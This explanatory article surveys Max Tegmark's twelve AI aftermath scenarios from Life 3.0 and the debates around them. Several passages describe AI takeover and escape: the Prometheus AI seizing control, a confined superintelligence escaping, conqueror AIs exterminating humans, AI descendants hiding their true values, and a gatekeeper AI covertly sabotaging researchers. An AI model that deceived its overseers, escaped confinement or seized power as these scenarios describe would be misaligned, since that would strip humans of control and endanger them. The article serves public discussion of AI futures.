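# Max Tegmark's twelve AI aftermath scenarios

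## Why did Max Tegmark list twelve futures?

The AI aftermath scenarios are twelve short descriptions of how the world might look long after people have built a machine far more intelligent than themselves, or have failed or refused to build one. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described them in chapter 5 of his popular book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter covers the next 10,000 years, and its scenarios range from a libertarian utopia that humans share with machines to a planet on which humanity has killed itself off. Tegmark asks readers which future they want rather than telling them which to expect. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he co-founded, put the same question to the public in an online survey.

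Tegmark grew up in Sweden, trained as a cosmologist and has taught physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2003. In 2014 he started the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with four others, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, to work on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI. FLI's *Our people* page now lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The institute has since become a campaigning organisation. TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), Amrita Khalid's profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, describes two of its open letters. In 2023 the institute urged companies to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Tegmark wrote the twelve scenarios earlier, when he was mainly trying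 to bring the public into a discussion that only specialists had been having.

### The terms

In chapter 1, Tegmark defines his terms so that readers don't misunderstand one another. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whatever those goals are. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Neither definition requires consciousness, by which he means subjective experience. This lets him ask later, as a separate question, whether people want their machines to be conscious.

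Humans might also become cyborgs or uploads. A cyborg combines a human body or brain with machine parts. An upload is a human mind running as software, which Tegmark treats as the extreme case of a cyborg. He doubts that uploading will be the first route to AGI. Engineers built a mechanical bird only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew, and he suspects that they will likewise find a simpler way to build a thinking machine than copying a brain. Still, cyborgs and uploads are part of the population in several of the scenarios.

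An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence as AI systems improve themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In chapter 4, Tegmark explains that if machine intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to its present level, so that dI/dt = kI, it grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/k units of time. A doubling might take hours or days if the AI can improve itself by rewriting its software alone, or months or years if it needs new hardware.

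The law holds only while k stays roughly constant, and nobody knows whether it would. Tegmark repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that further progress could become either harder or easier once machines pass the human level. He adds that an AGI costing $1 million for each hour of human-level work would make headlines but would not set off an intelligence explosion, since human programmers could improve it far more cheaply. The explosion would start when the machine's cost dropped well below their wages.

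### From what will happen to what should happen

*Life 3.0* begins with a story in which the Omegas, a secretive team inside a technology company, build Prometheus, an AI that is good at programming AI systems. They switch it on at nine on a Friday morning. It finishes redesigning itself for the first time by ten, and by nightfall its tenth version is ready to earn them money. In chapter 4 Tegmark follows the story to a takeover of the world and then varies the assumptions. A fast intelligence explosion would probably leave one power in charge, while a balance among many rival powers is more likely if the explosion takes years or decades. The people who start it might keep control or lose it to the AI.

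Tegmark does not choose between these paths. He writes that for each one, he knows at least one well-respected AI researcher who takes it seriously. Researchers disagreed even about when AGI would arrive. At a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, their median guess was 2055, though some guessed it would take centuries. At a follow-up conference two years later, the median was 2047.

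At the end of chapter 4, Tegmark calls his own question, "what will happen", a trick question because it treats the outcome as fixed. It would be reasonable to ask this if a technologically superior alien civilisation were on its way to Earth, since people would have little say in what happened to them. But humans would build an AI civilisation themselves, and could influence the result through what they chose to build. Tegmark therefore thinks it is better to ask what should happen, and he devotes chapter 5 to that question.

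A real disagreement lay behind the list. In chapter 1 Tegmark describes a party in Napa Valley in July 2015 at which Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued late into the night with Elon Musk. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of looking down on some forms of life merely because they were made of silicon instead of carbon. Part of this quarrel is about prediction, and evidence might settle that part. But two people could foresee exactly the same machine civilisation, with no humans left in it, and one might mourn it while the other was proud of it, a disagreement that no forecast would resolve.

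Chapter 5 accordingly opens with seven questions for the reader:

1. Should there be superintelligence at all?
2. Should humans continue to exist, give way to something else, become cyborgs, or live on as uploads or simulations?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should the aim be to maximise good experiences, to minimise suffering, or to let that sort itself out?
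6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should civilisation strive for a larger purpose that the reader can sympathise with, or is it enough that future beings seem content, even if their goals look trivial from here?

Tegmark suggests writing down tentative answers, reading the scenarios and then looking at the answers again. This can expose conflicts between answers that seem harmless on their own. For example, a reader may want superintelligence and also want humans firmly in control. Only one of the twelve scenarios, the enslaved god, clearly offers both. It depends on confinement, or keeping an AI cut off from the outside world so that it acts only through its human controllers. The Omegas try this with Prometheus, which has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a computer they control. A reader who dislikes holding a possibly conscious mind captive, or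 who doubts that confinement would work, has to give up one of these preferences.

### The twelve scenarios

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised the list for FLI on 28 August 2017, in almost the same words as the table in the book. The twelve scenarios are sorted below by what happens to humans and to superintelligence.

| Group | Scenario | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans live with a superintelligence | Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences. |
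| | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. |
| | Gatekeeper | One superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can; technology stalls for good. |
| | Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI looks after human happiness, but so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the wealth and technology it produces, for good or ill. |
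| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo and are unhappy about it. |
| Humans are replaced | Conquerors | AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by means they cannot understand. |
| | Descendants | AIs take over from humans gently enough that people look on them with a parent's pride. |
| Superintelligence is never built | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with no private property and a guaranteed income. |
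| | 1984 | A surveillance state under human leadership permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. |
| | Reversion | Humanity goes back to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. |
| | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease. |

Some scenarios don't fit neatly into these groups. The gatekeeper could go in the last group, since Tegmark counts it among the ways of preventing superintelligence when he sums up the chapter, but it is itself a superintelligence that people have to live under. Tegmark places the egalitarian utopia among the futures without superintelligence because nobody there has an incentive to build one, though such a rich, high-tech society presumably could. Reversion fits worst. In the chapter 5 version, Prometheus strips the world of modern technology and then destroys itself, so a superintelligence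 did once exist, though the farmers who come after it don't know this.

Tegmark chose the twelve scenarios to span the range of hopes and fears he had found in the literature. He says that the list is incomplete and that many of the scenarios lack detail. He assigns no probability to any of them. He does estimate the odds of an accidental nuclear war, but he gives no figure for human extinction. The number of similar scenarios doesn't indicate how likely they are either. Half of the twelve have humans living alongside a superintelligence because Tegmark thought that many versions of the arrangement were worth distinguishing.

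MIT's only connection to the list was that it employed Tegmark. Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) nevertheless credited the university with identifying twelve possible outcomes, which makes one professor's discussion prompts sound like the result of an institutional study.

### Who is doing the choosing?

Leonardo Impett, reviewing *Life 3.0* in issue 111 of New Left Review, complained that the book has more on the structure of the Milky Way than on how machine-learning systems work, and that it neglects their role in global capitalism. He was also suspicious of the AI safety movement's origins, which he traced largely to physicists and wealthy industrialists rather than to worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. He added that many researchers would doubt whether a machine with no body could learn about the world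 from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models trained largely on text have since weakened that last point considerably, while his complaint about capitalism has held up better.

The criticism that Tegmark overlooks capitalism is not quite fair to the whole book. In chapter 3 he discusses jobs and inequality at length, drawing on the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who argue that digital technology shifts income from workers to the owners of companies. He compares the three big Detroit carmakers in 1990 with Google, Apple and Facebook in 2014. The technology companies had nearly the same combined revenue as the carmakers, but a ninth of the employees and thirty times the stock market value.

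In chapter 5, though, the subject nearly drops out. The third of the seven opening questions is whether humans or machines should be in control, but none of the seven is about which humans. Yet whether the enslaved god scenario is good or terrible depends entirely on who controls the AI. Property does come up in the two utopias, but only as a rule in a society that is already established. The chapter mostly leaves out how anyone would get there from today's distribution of ownership, and this is where Impett's objection has force. Asking "what future do we want?" assumes a "we" that can decide, when a few companies and their investors may already be deciding.

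Tegmark starts with goals because "if we don't know what we want, we're unlikely to get it." This seems right. People who object to the way companies are building AI also need some idea of what they would rather have, and comparing the worlds AI might lead to is a reasonable way to find out. But incentives can still keep people from getting what they want, as two of Tegmark's own examples show. He writes in chapter 5 that no reasonable leader wants a nuclear war, yet one could still start by accident. He also argues that if some countries gave up a powerful technology, those that kept it would gradually gain the wealth and power to take over.

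His emphasis has since shifted. By August 2026, TIME reported, he was blaming weak regulation for a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies neglect safety to ship products quickly. That complaint about competition between firms is much closer to Impett's subject than anything in the seven questions.

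## How would humans live in the six futures they share with a superintelligence?

Humans survive alongside at least one superintelligence in six of the twelve scenarios, but they give it orders only in the enslaved god scenario. In the other five, how they live depends on the machines' goals or on agreements among the machines. Each scenario therefore has to show people living lives worth living and explain why the arrangement would last for thousands of years.

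### Libertarian utopia

In this scenario Earth has three kinds of zone. Many competing superintelligences own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. In the mixed zones, humans live among robots, cyborgs and uploads. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine with general intelligence at or above human level. The only law anywhere protects the private property of humans and machines. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell property there to non-humans.

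Life in the human-only zones is much like today's, but richer, with little poverty and cures for most diseases. Most minds in the mixed zones are software. They can copy themselves, merge with other minds or move between robot bodies, and they feel immortal because they keep backups. Tegmark imagines uploaded versions of Larry Page, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec building virtual worlds to explore together. They occasionally fly through the real world in winged robot bodies.

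Land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, so it becomes extremely expensive compared with everything else. In the mixed zones, most landowners sell a small fraction of their land to AIs in return for a basic income for themselves and their descendants forever. Tegmark gives no figures, but some made-up ones show why both sides would agree. Suppose a family owns 10 hectares and earns $1,000 a year from each, while a machine could earn $500,000 a year from each. By selling half a hectare, the family gives up $500 a year. The buyer gains $250,000 a year, so it could pay the family $100,000 a year and keep $150,000. If a machine earns m per hectare each year and the family needs c a year to live on, the smallest plot that could support the family is c/m hectares. That is a fifth of a hectare if the family needs $100,000 a year, and it shrinks as the machines become more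 productive.

The deal does nothing for people who own no land. Extending the income to the seller's uploads is also odd, because an upload can copy itself at will, and the buyer would owe more with every copy unless the contract set a limit. The sellers take a risk too, because they exchange land for a promise that a far more intelligent party must keep forever. If they leased the land instead, they would keep the title but still need the machines to honour the lease.

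Kurzweil argues that AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark is unconvinced, because human genes created human brains, yet people still thwart their genes' "goals" by using birth control. He also doubts that a balance of power among superintelligences would hold for millennia, since they might merge or the smartest might take over. Even without breaking the law, a superhumanly persuasive AI could talk people out of their land by offering a life of luxury or a cure for a sick child. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* makes a similar point, that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. One commenter replied that if companies succeed in training AIs to obey the law, today's money and ownership might carry over because nobody has time to replace them.

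Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would also have a self-interested reason to respect human property. If they seized everything humans owned, each AI would have to worry about being next, and trade and investment would suffer. He compares humans to Alaskans. The other 49 American states could take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion by his estimate, by amending the Constitution, and could easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere. On this view, humans would be safe even if they did no useful work and lived entirely off what they owned.

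The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have rights to own property, make contracts and sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they model humans and AIs as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would gain from peace. Contracts offer a way out of this, because the profits of continued trade can outweigh the gains from one victory. Salib and Goldstein don't regard this as a complete solution, and it works only if humans have something to trade. They argue that human labour could stay worth buying for longer than many expect. In the libertarian utopia, though, machines do every job better and cheaper, and all they want from humans is land, which they could take.

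*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers arguments like Assadi's. It argues that AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring that of humans, just as a man who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief. They might also inspect each other's minds to check who was trustworthy. Assadi doubts that this would work well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But he accepts that his argument fails if a single AI outpaces all the others. He also thinks AIs are more likely to seize human property if a separate, very powerful society of them suddenly meets human society than if many different AIs develop gradually inside organisations that include people.

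The libertarian utopia looks like one of the more dangerous of these cases. The superintelligences live in their own zones, and their economy has little to do with that of the human-only zones. Assadi gives a decent reason for AIs to respect human property early on, when taking it would disrupt companies and courts that they also rely on. That reason would be much weaker after a thousand years of living apart.

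Even a stable version would permit terrible things. People could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy in a virtual world, presumably because the copy would count as property. People without property could end up in squalor or servitude. Tegmark cites Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, in which AI makes most Americans unemployable and they live out their days in dreary, robot-run welfare housing. The rival egalitarian utopia, which abolishes property, comes from the same novel.

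### Benevolent dictator

A single superintelligence could prevent this suffering by taking charge of everything. In this scenario, the Omegas work out how to make Prometheus want a flourishing human society, then hand it control. Prometheus works from a subtle idea of what humans have evolved to value, rather than simply maximising the happiness people report, which it could do by putting everyone on a morphine drip.

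Because people want different things, the AI divides Earth into sectors. Some are for learning, art, parties, computer games, wildlife or old-fashioned farming, and many are religious and strictly enforce the rules of their faith. The AI forbids people everywhere to harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own laws, except a libertarian one whose residents are proud of having none. Anyone who breaks a local law can accept the punishment or leave that sector forever. For example, two women who become lovers in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison can either go to jail or move away and never again see the friends who stay behind.

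Machines do all the necessary work, and nobody is poor or ill. A person might spend a week learning the laws of physics the AI has discovered, party all weekend and then rest at a beach for a few days. Everyone wears a bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them.

According to Tegmark, most people approve of this system, and anyone who suffers under it chooses to. But people who want more say over their society keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal, so only the AI can tell how many of them there are. Children learn that they may leave the sector they grew up in, but they could lose their family if they do. Some losses are the same in every sector. For example, the AI limits how many children people have, and nobody can vote it out.

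The other complaint is that nothing people do matters much. Scientists can only rediscover what the AI already knows, and inventors can only make what it would supply on request. Tegmark compares this with a 1989 novel by Julian Barnes, in which a man in a heaven that grants every wish eventually grows bored and asks to stop existing. This might not trouble everyone, since plenty of people enjoy climbing mountains that others have already climbed. It seems worse that nobody could correct a mistake. If the programmers got human flourishing slightly wrong, the ban on rival superintelligences would prevent anyone from building a better one.

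### Gatekeeper

The gatekeeper lets people govern themselves and interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's colleague at FLI, suggested the idea. Humans might live in something like the egalitarian utopia, alongside cyborgs and with help from robots slightly less intelligent than people.

The AI would begin gently, by spreading the idea that humans should run their own affairs and do without superintelligence. If some researchers still tried to build one, it would discourage them, then distract them and finally sabotage their work. It might use nanotechnology to erase their progress from their computers and memories without their knowing.

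Under the gatekeeper, however, technology never gets past a certain point. People never get the cures that only a superintelligence could find, and if they need a superintelligence's help to settle other star systems, they stay in this one. The gatekeeper also has no interest in their welfare, and would let them torture one another or go extinct as long as they didn't build a rival superintelligence. They might also have less freedom than the description suggests. If better brain implants or faster computers could lead to superintelligence, even the least interference needed to prevent it might be a great deal.

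The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed a kinder guardian with a fixed term. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its goals include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and preventing any technology that would threaten this work. It would be strongly inclined to avoid anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Humans would use that time to work out how to make the successor safe.

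Goertzel argues that nobody can realistically halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human authorities will be less and less able to keep watch. He thinks a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably shared human values. He also considers a permanent halt undesirable, so the Nanny has to step down. However, Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a version that would hold back runaway AI progress forever, which is closer to the gatekeeper. Tegmark likens the Nanny to his protector god, except that the Nanny doesn't hide.

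| | Gatekeeper | Nanny AI | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Prevent another superintelligence | Keep humanity safe while it prepares for a more powerful AI | Make humans happy while they feel in control |
| Help with disease and poverty | None | Yes, openly | As much as secrecy allows |
| Do people know about it? | Probably, though not about all its sabotage | Yes | Many doubt that it exists |
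| How long does it last? | Forever | About 200 years | No fixed end |

Goertzel admits that his plan is "odious", but says the same of government, which he thinks people need anyway. He imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, and answers only "Oops." According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly AI.

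Goertzel would avoid one of those problems by building a Nanny that is reluctant to change its own goals or to raise its intelligence quickly. The gatekeeper's designers can't do this, because their AI has to become superintelligent by repeatedly redesigning itself while keeping its original goal. That goal is simpler than the Nanny's, but preserving it through such changes is the kind of problem Goertzel considered well beyond the science of his time.

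### Protector god

People under a protector god lead fairly ordinary lives with unusually good luck. The AI watches everything and intervenes only in ways that look like coincidence. Tegmark suggests that a protector god in the 1930s might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep. The AI has almost unlimited power, and the arrangement lasts because people don't know enough about it to object.

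Tegmark distinguishes the protector god from the benevolent dictator using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has food and safety near the bottom and more complex needs above them. The dictator meets the basic needs perfectly but leaves people short of purpose. The protector god cares more about purpose and has to neglect some basic needs to provide it. People would notice if it prevented every disaster, so it lets some preventable suffering happen. In the film *The Imitation Game*, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park make a similar choice during the Second World War. They learn of planned German submarine attacks but act on only a fraction of the warnings, so that the enemy won't guess the code is broken.

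The AI also has to hold back technology. Humans can use only what they can reinvent from its hints and understand for themselves, and the AI may slow their progress further so that it stays far enough ahead to remain hidden.

Some religious scholars say that a good God allows suffering in order to leave people some freedom. The protector god allows it to preserve only a feeling of freedom, on the grounds that this feeling makes people happier overall. That may be enough for anyone who cares solely about happiness, but it means a parent can lose a child to a disease the AI knows how to cure so that other people can feel independent. The parent never agreed to this, and nobody can ask the AI to change how much it intervenes, because it can't discuss the matter without revealing itself.

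### Enslaved god

In this scenario, humans, or some of them, hold power by keeping a superintelligence confined. The Prometheus story ends this way if the Omegas never free the AI and it never escapes. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this outcome by default. He quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of a leading AI association, who said in a 2015 interview that "Machines are our slaves."

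In the enslaved god scenario, everyone else's life depends on the people who control the superintelligence. The controllers could end disease, poverty and crime, or they could have people worship them as gods and fight as gladiators for their entertainment. If rival groups each had an enslaved god, a group that thought its AI was stronger might strike first. The weaker side might then loosen its AI's confinement in the hope of winning.

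Even a single group with good intentions would have to govern well for thousands of years, and its goals could become horrible within a few generations. A lone leader can act efficiently, but power corrupts and succession is risky. The AI may change the values of leaders who are too open to outside influence, but leaders who are too closed to it can't adapt. The Catholic Church is the only organisation Tegmark can name that has survived for two millennia, and some critics think it has changed too little while others think it has changed too much.

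Confinement may also fail. Cautious controllers would guard against this by using only technology they could understand and build themselves, so their world would be less advanced than one with a free superintelligence.

Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Life 3.0* (2017), complained that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling such godlike machines will be almost impossible. The two positions are consistent, because the difficulty is a reason to start early or not to build the machines at all. But the difficulty is a serious objection to the enslaved god scenario, in which people have to keep control of a far more intelligent machine every year, whereas the makers of a benevolent dictator have to get its goals right only once, before they give up control. If the risk of escape were one in a thousand each year, a figure chosen purely for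 illustration, the chance of going 10,000 years without an escape would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

If the AI is conscious, successful confinement might itself be a moral disaster. Tegmark notes that it could also be called solitary confinement, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for making a conscious AI suffer. Slave owners have always found reasons to think that their slaves were inferior or better off enslaved, and people could easily reuse these excuses for machines. An AI would not necessarily feel what a human would feel in its place, though. Programmers might be able to build one that enjoys serving people or has no emotions. The AI researcher Jeff Hawkins expects the first superhuman machines to lack emotions by default, since they would be simpler and cheaper to build that way. But perhaps any highly intelligent system with a goal would have preferences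 that gave its existence meaning, in which case its captivity would matter morally.

A more drastic solution is to build only machines without consciousness, if anyone can discover what consciousness requires. But if such a machine escaped and killed everyone, nobody would be left to experience the universe, which Tegmark considers arguably the worst outcome imaginable. Humans could instead let a conscious AI spend most of its computing power on an enjoyable virtual world for itself. It would then have a reason to escape, because it could use more computers outside to enrich that world.

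### Zookeeper

The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, perhaps only enough to breed, for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Keeping them takes almost none of its resources. The humans have food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch, but they resent their captivity. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please visitors rather than pandas, and for the same reason he expects human life under the zookeeper to be less fulfilling than it could be.

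The zookeeper scenario is much like the benevolent dictatorship, and Tegmark even describes the dictator's Earth as an enriched zoo. In both, one AI has all the power, and humans can neither remove it nor do without it. But the dictator wants humans to flourish, so it gives them education, fun and a choice of places to live, while the zookeeper only wants humans to look at. It has no reason to care if they are unhappy unless this makes them ill or dull. It also has no reason to keep more of them than it needs, and nothing protects them if it loses interest.

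Tegmark also describes another way the zookeeper scenario could come about. Programmers trying to build something like the benevolent dictator design a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. They get a zookeeper instead because they asked for too little. The AI confines people to a giant happiness factory, where it feeds them and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of Earth and the cosmos for other purposes.

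## What happens in the six futures where humans are replaced or superintelligence is never built?

In the conquerors and descendants scenarios, AIs replace humans entirely, whereas the AI in the zookeeper scenario keeps some humans alive. The egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion and self-destruction scenarios have no superintelligence. Each needs a barrier that prevents people from building one, and some of these barriers would last much longer than others.

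### Conquerors

The AI in this scenario kills everyone, probably by a method people don't understand until it is too late. Tegmark suggests that it might see humans as a threat because they keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch and have often come close to using them by accident. It might also object to humans driving other species extinct, or expect too many people to resist its takeover.

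A superintelligence could destroy humans without hating them. Nick Bostrom made this point in 2003 with a deliberately silly example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. Such a machine could turn human atoms into paper clips. A machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goal. Tegmark compares ordinary chess programs with programs for losing chess, which are about equally clever but play to lose.

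The conflict arises because almost any large project needs energy and materials, which humans need too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually divert resources from human use. If it wanted enough energy, it could capture all of the Sun's light and leave Earth dark. An AI with no concern for people would have no reason to spare Earth's share of the light, even though that share is only about one part in 2.2 billion. Humans left alone would also still have bombs and could build a rival AI.

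Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Boaz Barak debated how likely an AI is to want so much in the comments on Scott Aaronson and Barak's blog post *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). The post mentioned the usual picture of an AI with a "strong but weirdly-specific goal", and Yudkowsky replied that the goal need not be single or strange. He argued that an AI might have thousands of small desires, most of them easy to satisfy, but people would still die if a few required using up the nearby galaxies and none was for humans to live happily. Barak answered that wanting whole galaxies is itself a strong assumption. He said most humans would recoil from any goal that used up even the Earth, and that humans have become more careful about preserving other species. He added that no AI could predict the distant future, so it would have reason to keep humans in case they proved useful.

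Barak is right that nobody has shown AIs would have unlimited desires, though one open-ended desire among thousands is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. Human usefulness is a decent reason for AIs to keep a few people, but not to leave them the planet. A small breeding population would be enough to keep humans available, and those people would be living in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

Tegmark doesn't expect a war like the one in the *Terminator* films. He imagines elephants 100,000 years ago wondering why humans would ever kill them, and how such small, weak animals could. The elephants would not have guessed that humans would want ivory for ornaments or shoot them with bullets. Humans have since driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct, and Tegmark expects that a superintelligence would eliminate humans faster if it wanted them gone.

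He also argues that killing everyone would be far more than 10% worse than killing 90%, because it would prevent the births of all later generations, perhaps over billions of years. Some people hope that a better species will replace humanity, but Tegmark replies that a more powerful civilisation isn't necessarily a better one. In a story he adapts from Hans Moravec, humans receive a computer program by radio from space and run it. It becomes a superintelligence, covers the planets with factories and surrounds the Sun to power antennas the size of the solar system. The last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent, but the antennas only rebroadcast the original message, which will trick the next civilisation that hears it.

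### Descendants

Moravec took a kinder view of replacement. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected humans to benefit from intelligent machines for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". In Tegmark's version, the AIs offer every human a lovable robot child who learns from its human parent, adopts their values and makes them proud. A global one-child policy gradually phases humans out, and the AIs treat them so well that the last generations consider themselves the luckiest ever.

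If every couple had exactly one human child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Tegmark adds that a one-child policy may be unnecessary. Birth rates have fallen without one in countries such as Japan and Germany, and people with enough money and entertainment might not bother to have children.

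The most serious objection is that the successors might not be conscious. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because the children will enjoy their lives. If the robots experience nothing, the comparison fails. Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson and Barak's post, wrote that it didn't matter much whether future beings were human, as long as they had interesting and joyous lives. That also requires them to be conscious. Watching the robots wouldn't show whether they are, because AIs designed them to win people's affection.

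The AIs might also be lying about their values and waiting to make paper clips until the last human has died happy. Tegmark compares the arrangement to a will that nobody will be alive to enforce. He says that, over the billions of years to come, the conquerors and descendants scenarios differ only in how the AIs treat the last few generations of humans. This seems too strong, because AIs that really had adopted human values could also do much better things with those billions of years. But the humans deciding whether to step aside could not be sure of this.

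### Egalitarian utopia

Marshall Brain's egalitarian utopia has money but no private property. People share designs freely, as programmers share open-source software, and robots use recycled materials to build whatever anyone asks for. The government gives everyone a monthly income to spend on goods and rent. The income is large enough for any reasonable need, but it keeps people from hoarding land or products.

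Many residents have brain implants that connect them to a network called Vertebrane. They can share their experiences through it, or watch a film while it exercises their bodies. It can also take control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime.

The lack of any incentive to build a superintelligence would do little to prevent one. Brain argues that people would keep inventing things without patents or profits, because curiosity and the admiration of others also motivate them. Einstein, for example, didn't develop special relativity to make money. If so, curious people would also keep trying to build a superintelligence, and they would have more free time to do it.

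Tegmark doubts that the society would last. Some residents, called Vites, live almost entirely in virtual reality and regard their bodies as a distraction. They would naturally want to upload their minds, and then nothing obvious would stop them from increasing their own intelligence explosively. Vertebrane might become superintelligent too. Tegmark also objects on moral grounds that robots that appear rather intelligent do nearly all the work, while people take it for granted that the robots aren't conscious and have no rights.

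### 1984

In the 1984 scenario, humans enforce a ban on superintelligence without a gatekeeper's help. Giving up a dangerous technology doesn't have to involve a police state. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that humanity voluntarily give up some of its most dangerous technologies, including very intelligent machines.

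Tegmark thinks only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology on a broad scale, because any country that refused would overtake the rest. For example, the Chinese invented gunpowder but developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans, and Britain defeated them in the First Opium War.

Such a state would be easier to run now than in the past. A former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled being able to tap only 40 phones at a time. A future government could record every call, email and card payment, track everyone by phone and camera, and use AI well below human level to pick out possible rebels. In Tegmark's version, people watch one another under rules that nobody can change, with no dictator in charge, and the official records no longer mention superintelligence.

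Tegmark has this state last for many millennia, though he admits that past totalitarian states generally collapsed. The state needs computers and machine learning to watch people, so it has to preserve much of the knowledge required to build a superintelligence. Some officials must also know enough about the forbidden research to recognise it.

Banning one kind of AI might take much less force than banning technology in general, and the Future of Life Institute called for this narrower kind of ban in 2025. If building a superintelligence took a few enormous data centres, inspectors could find them. Aaronson and Barak considered a worse case, in which almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build a world-destroying AI without exotic materials. They thought perhaps only a worldwide agreement backed by military force could then prevent it. So a ban might begin as an ordinary treaty and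 need more and more surveillance as computing became cheaper.

### Reversion

Reversion is forced on people through mass killing, so the comparison in Conn's summary with the Amish, who choose their way of life, makes it sound too peaceful. In the full version, the Omegas have taken over the world, and a propaganda campaign praises the farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic, which the authorities blame on terrorists, then reduces humanity to about 100 million people, little more than 1% of today's population. It kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots demolish the cities, factories and paved roads, and survivors learn to farm with early medieval tools. The robots then dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus.

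All this gives humanity a little over 1,000 years, about as long as people forgot some Roman technologies before the Renaissance. Planners could lengthen the delay, for example by making people forget farming too, but Tegmark thinks they would eventually either recover modern technology or go extinct. Medieval farmers couldn't deflect an asteroid or stop the Sun from boiling away the oceans in about a billion years.

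### Self-destruction

Human extinction is the only one of these barriers that would certainly be permanent. Tegmark concentrates on nuclear war as a possible cause. He thinks the chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably higher than one in a thousand each year. If that risk never fell, the chance of a war within 10,000 years would be more than 99.99%. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool much of the farmland in the United States, Europe, Russia and China by about 20°C for the first two summers, and by about half that ten years later.

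Tegmark reports that most scientists expect some people to survive a nuclear war, even one that kills 90% of humanity. That would leave about 800 million people, eight times as many as in the reversion scenario, and some of them would still know how modern technology worked. They might well get back to AI research sooner than the farmers in that scenario would.

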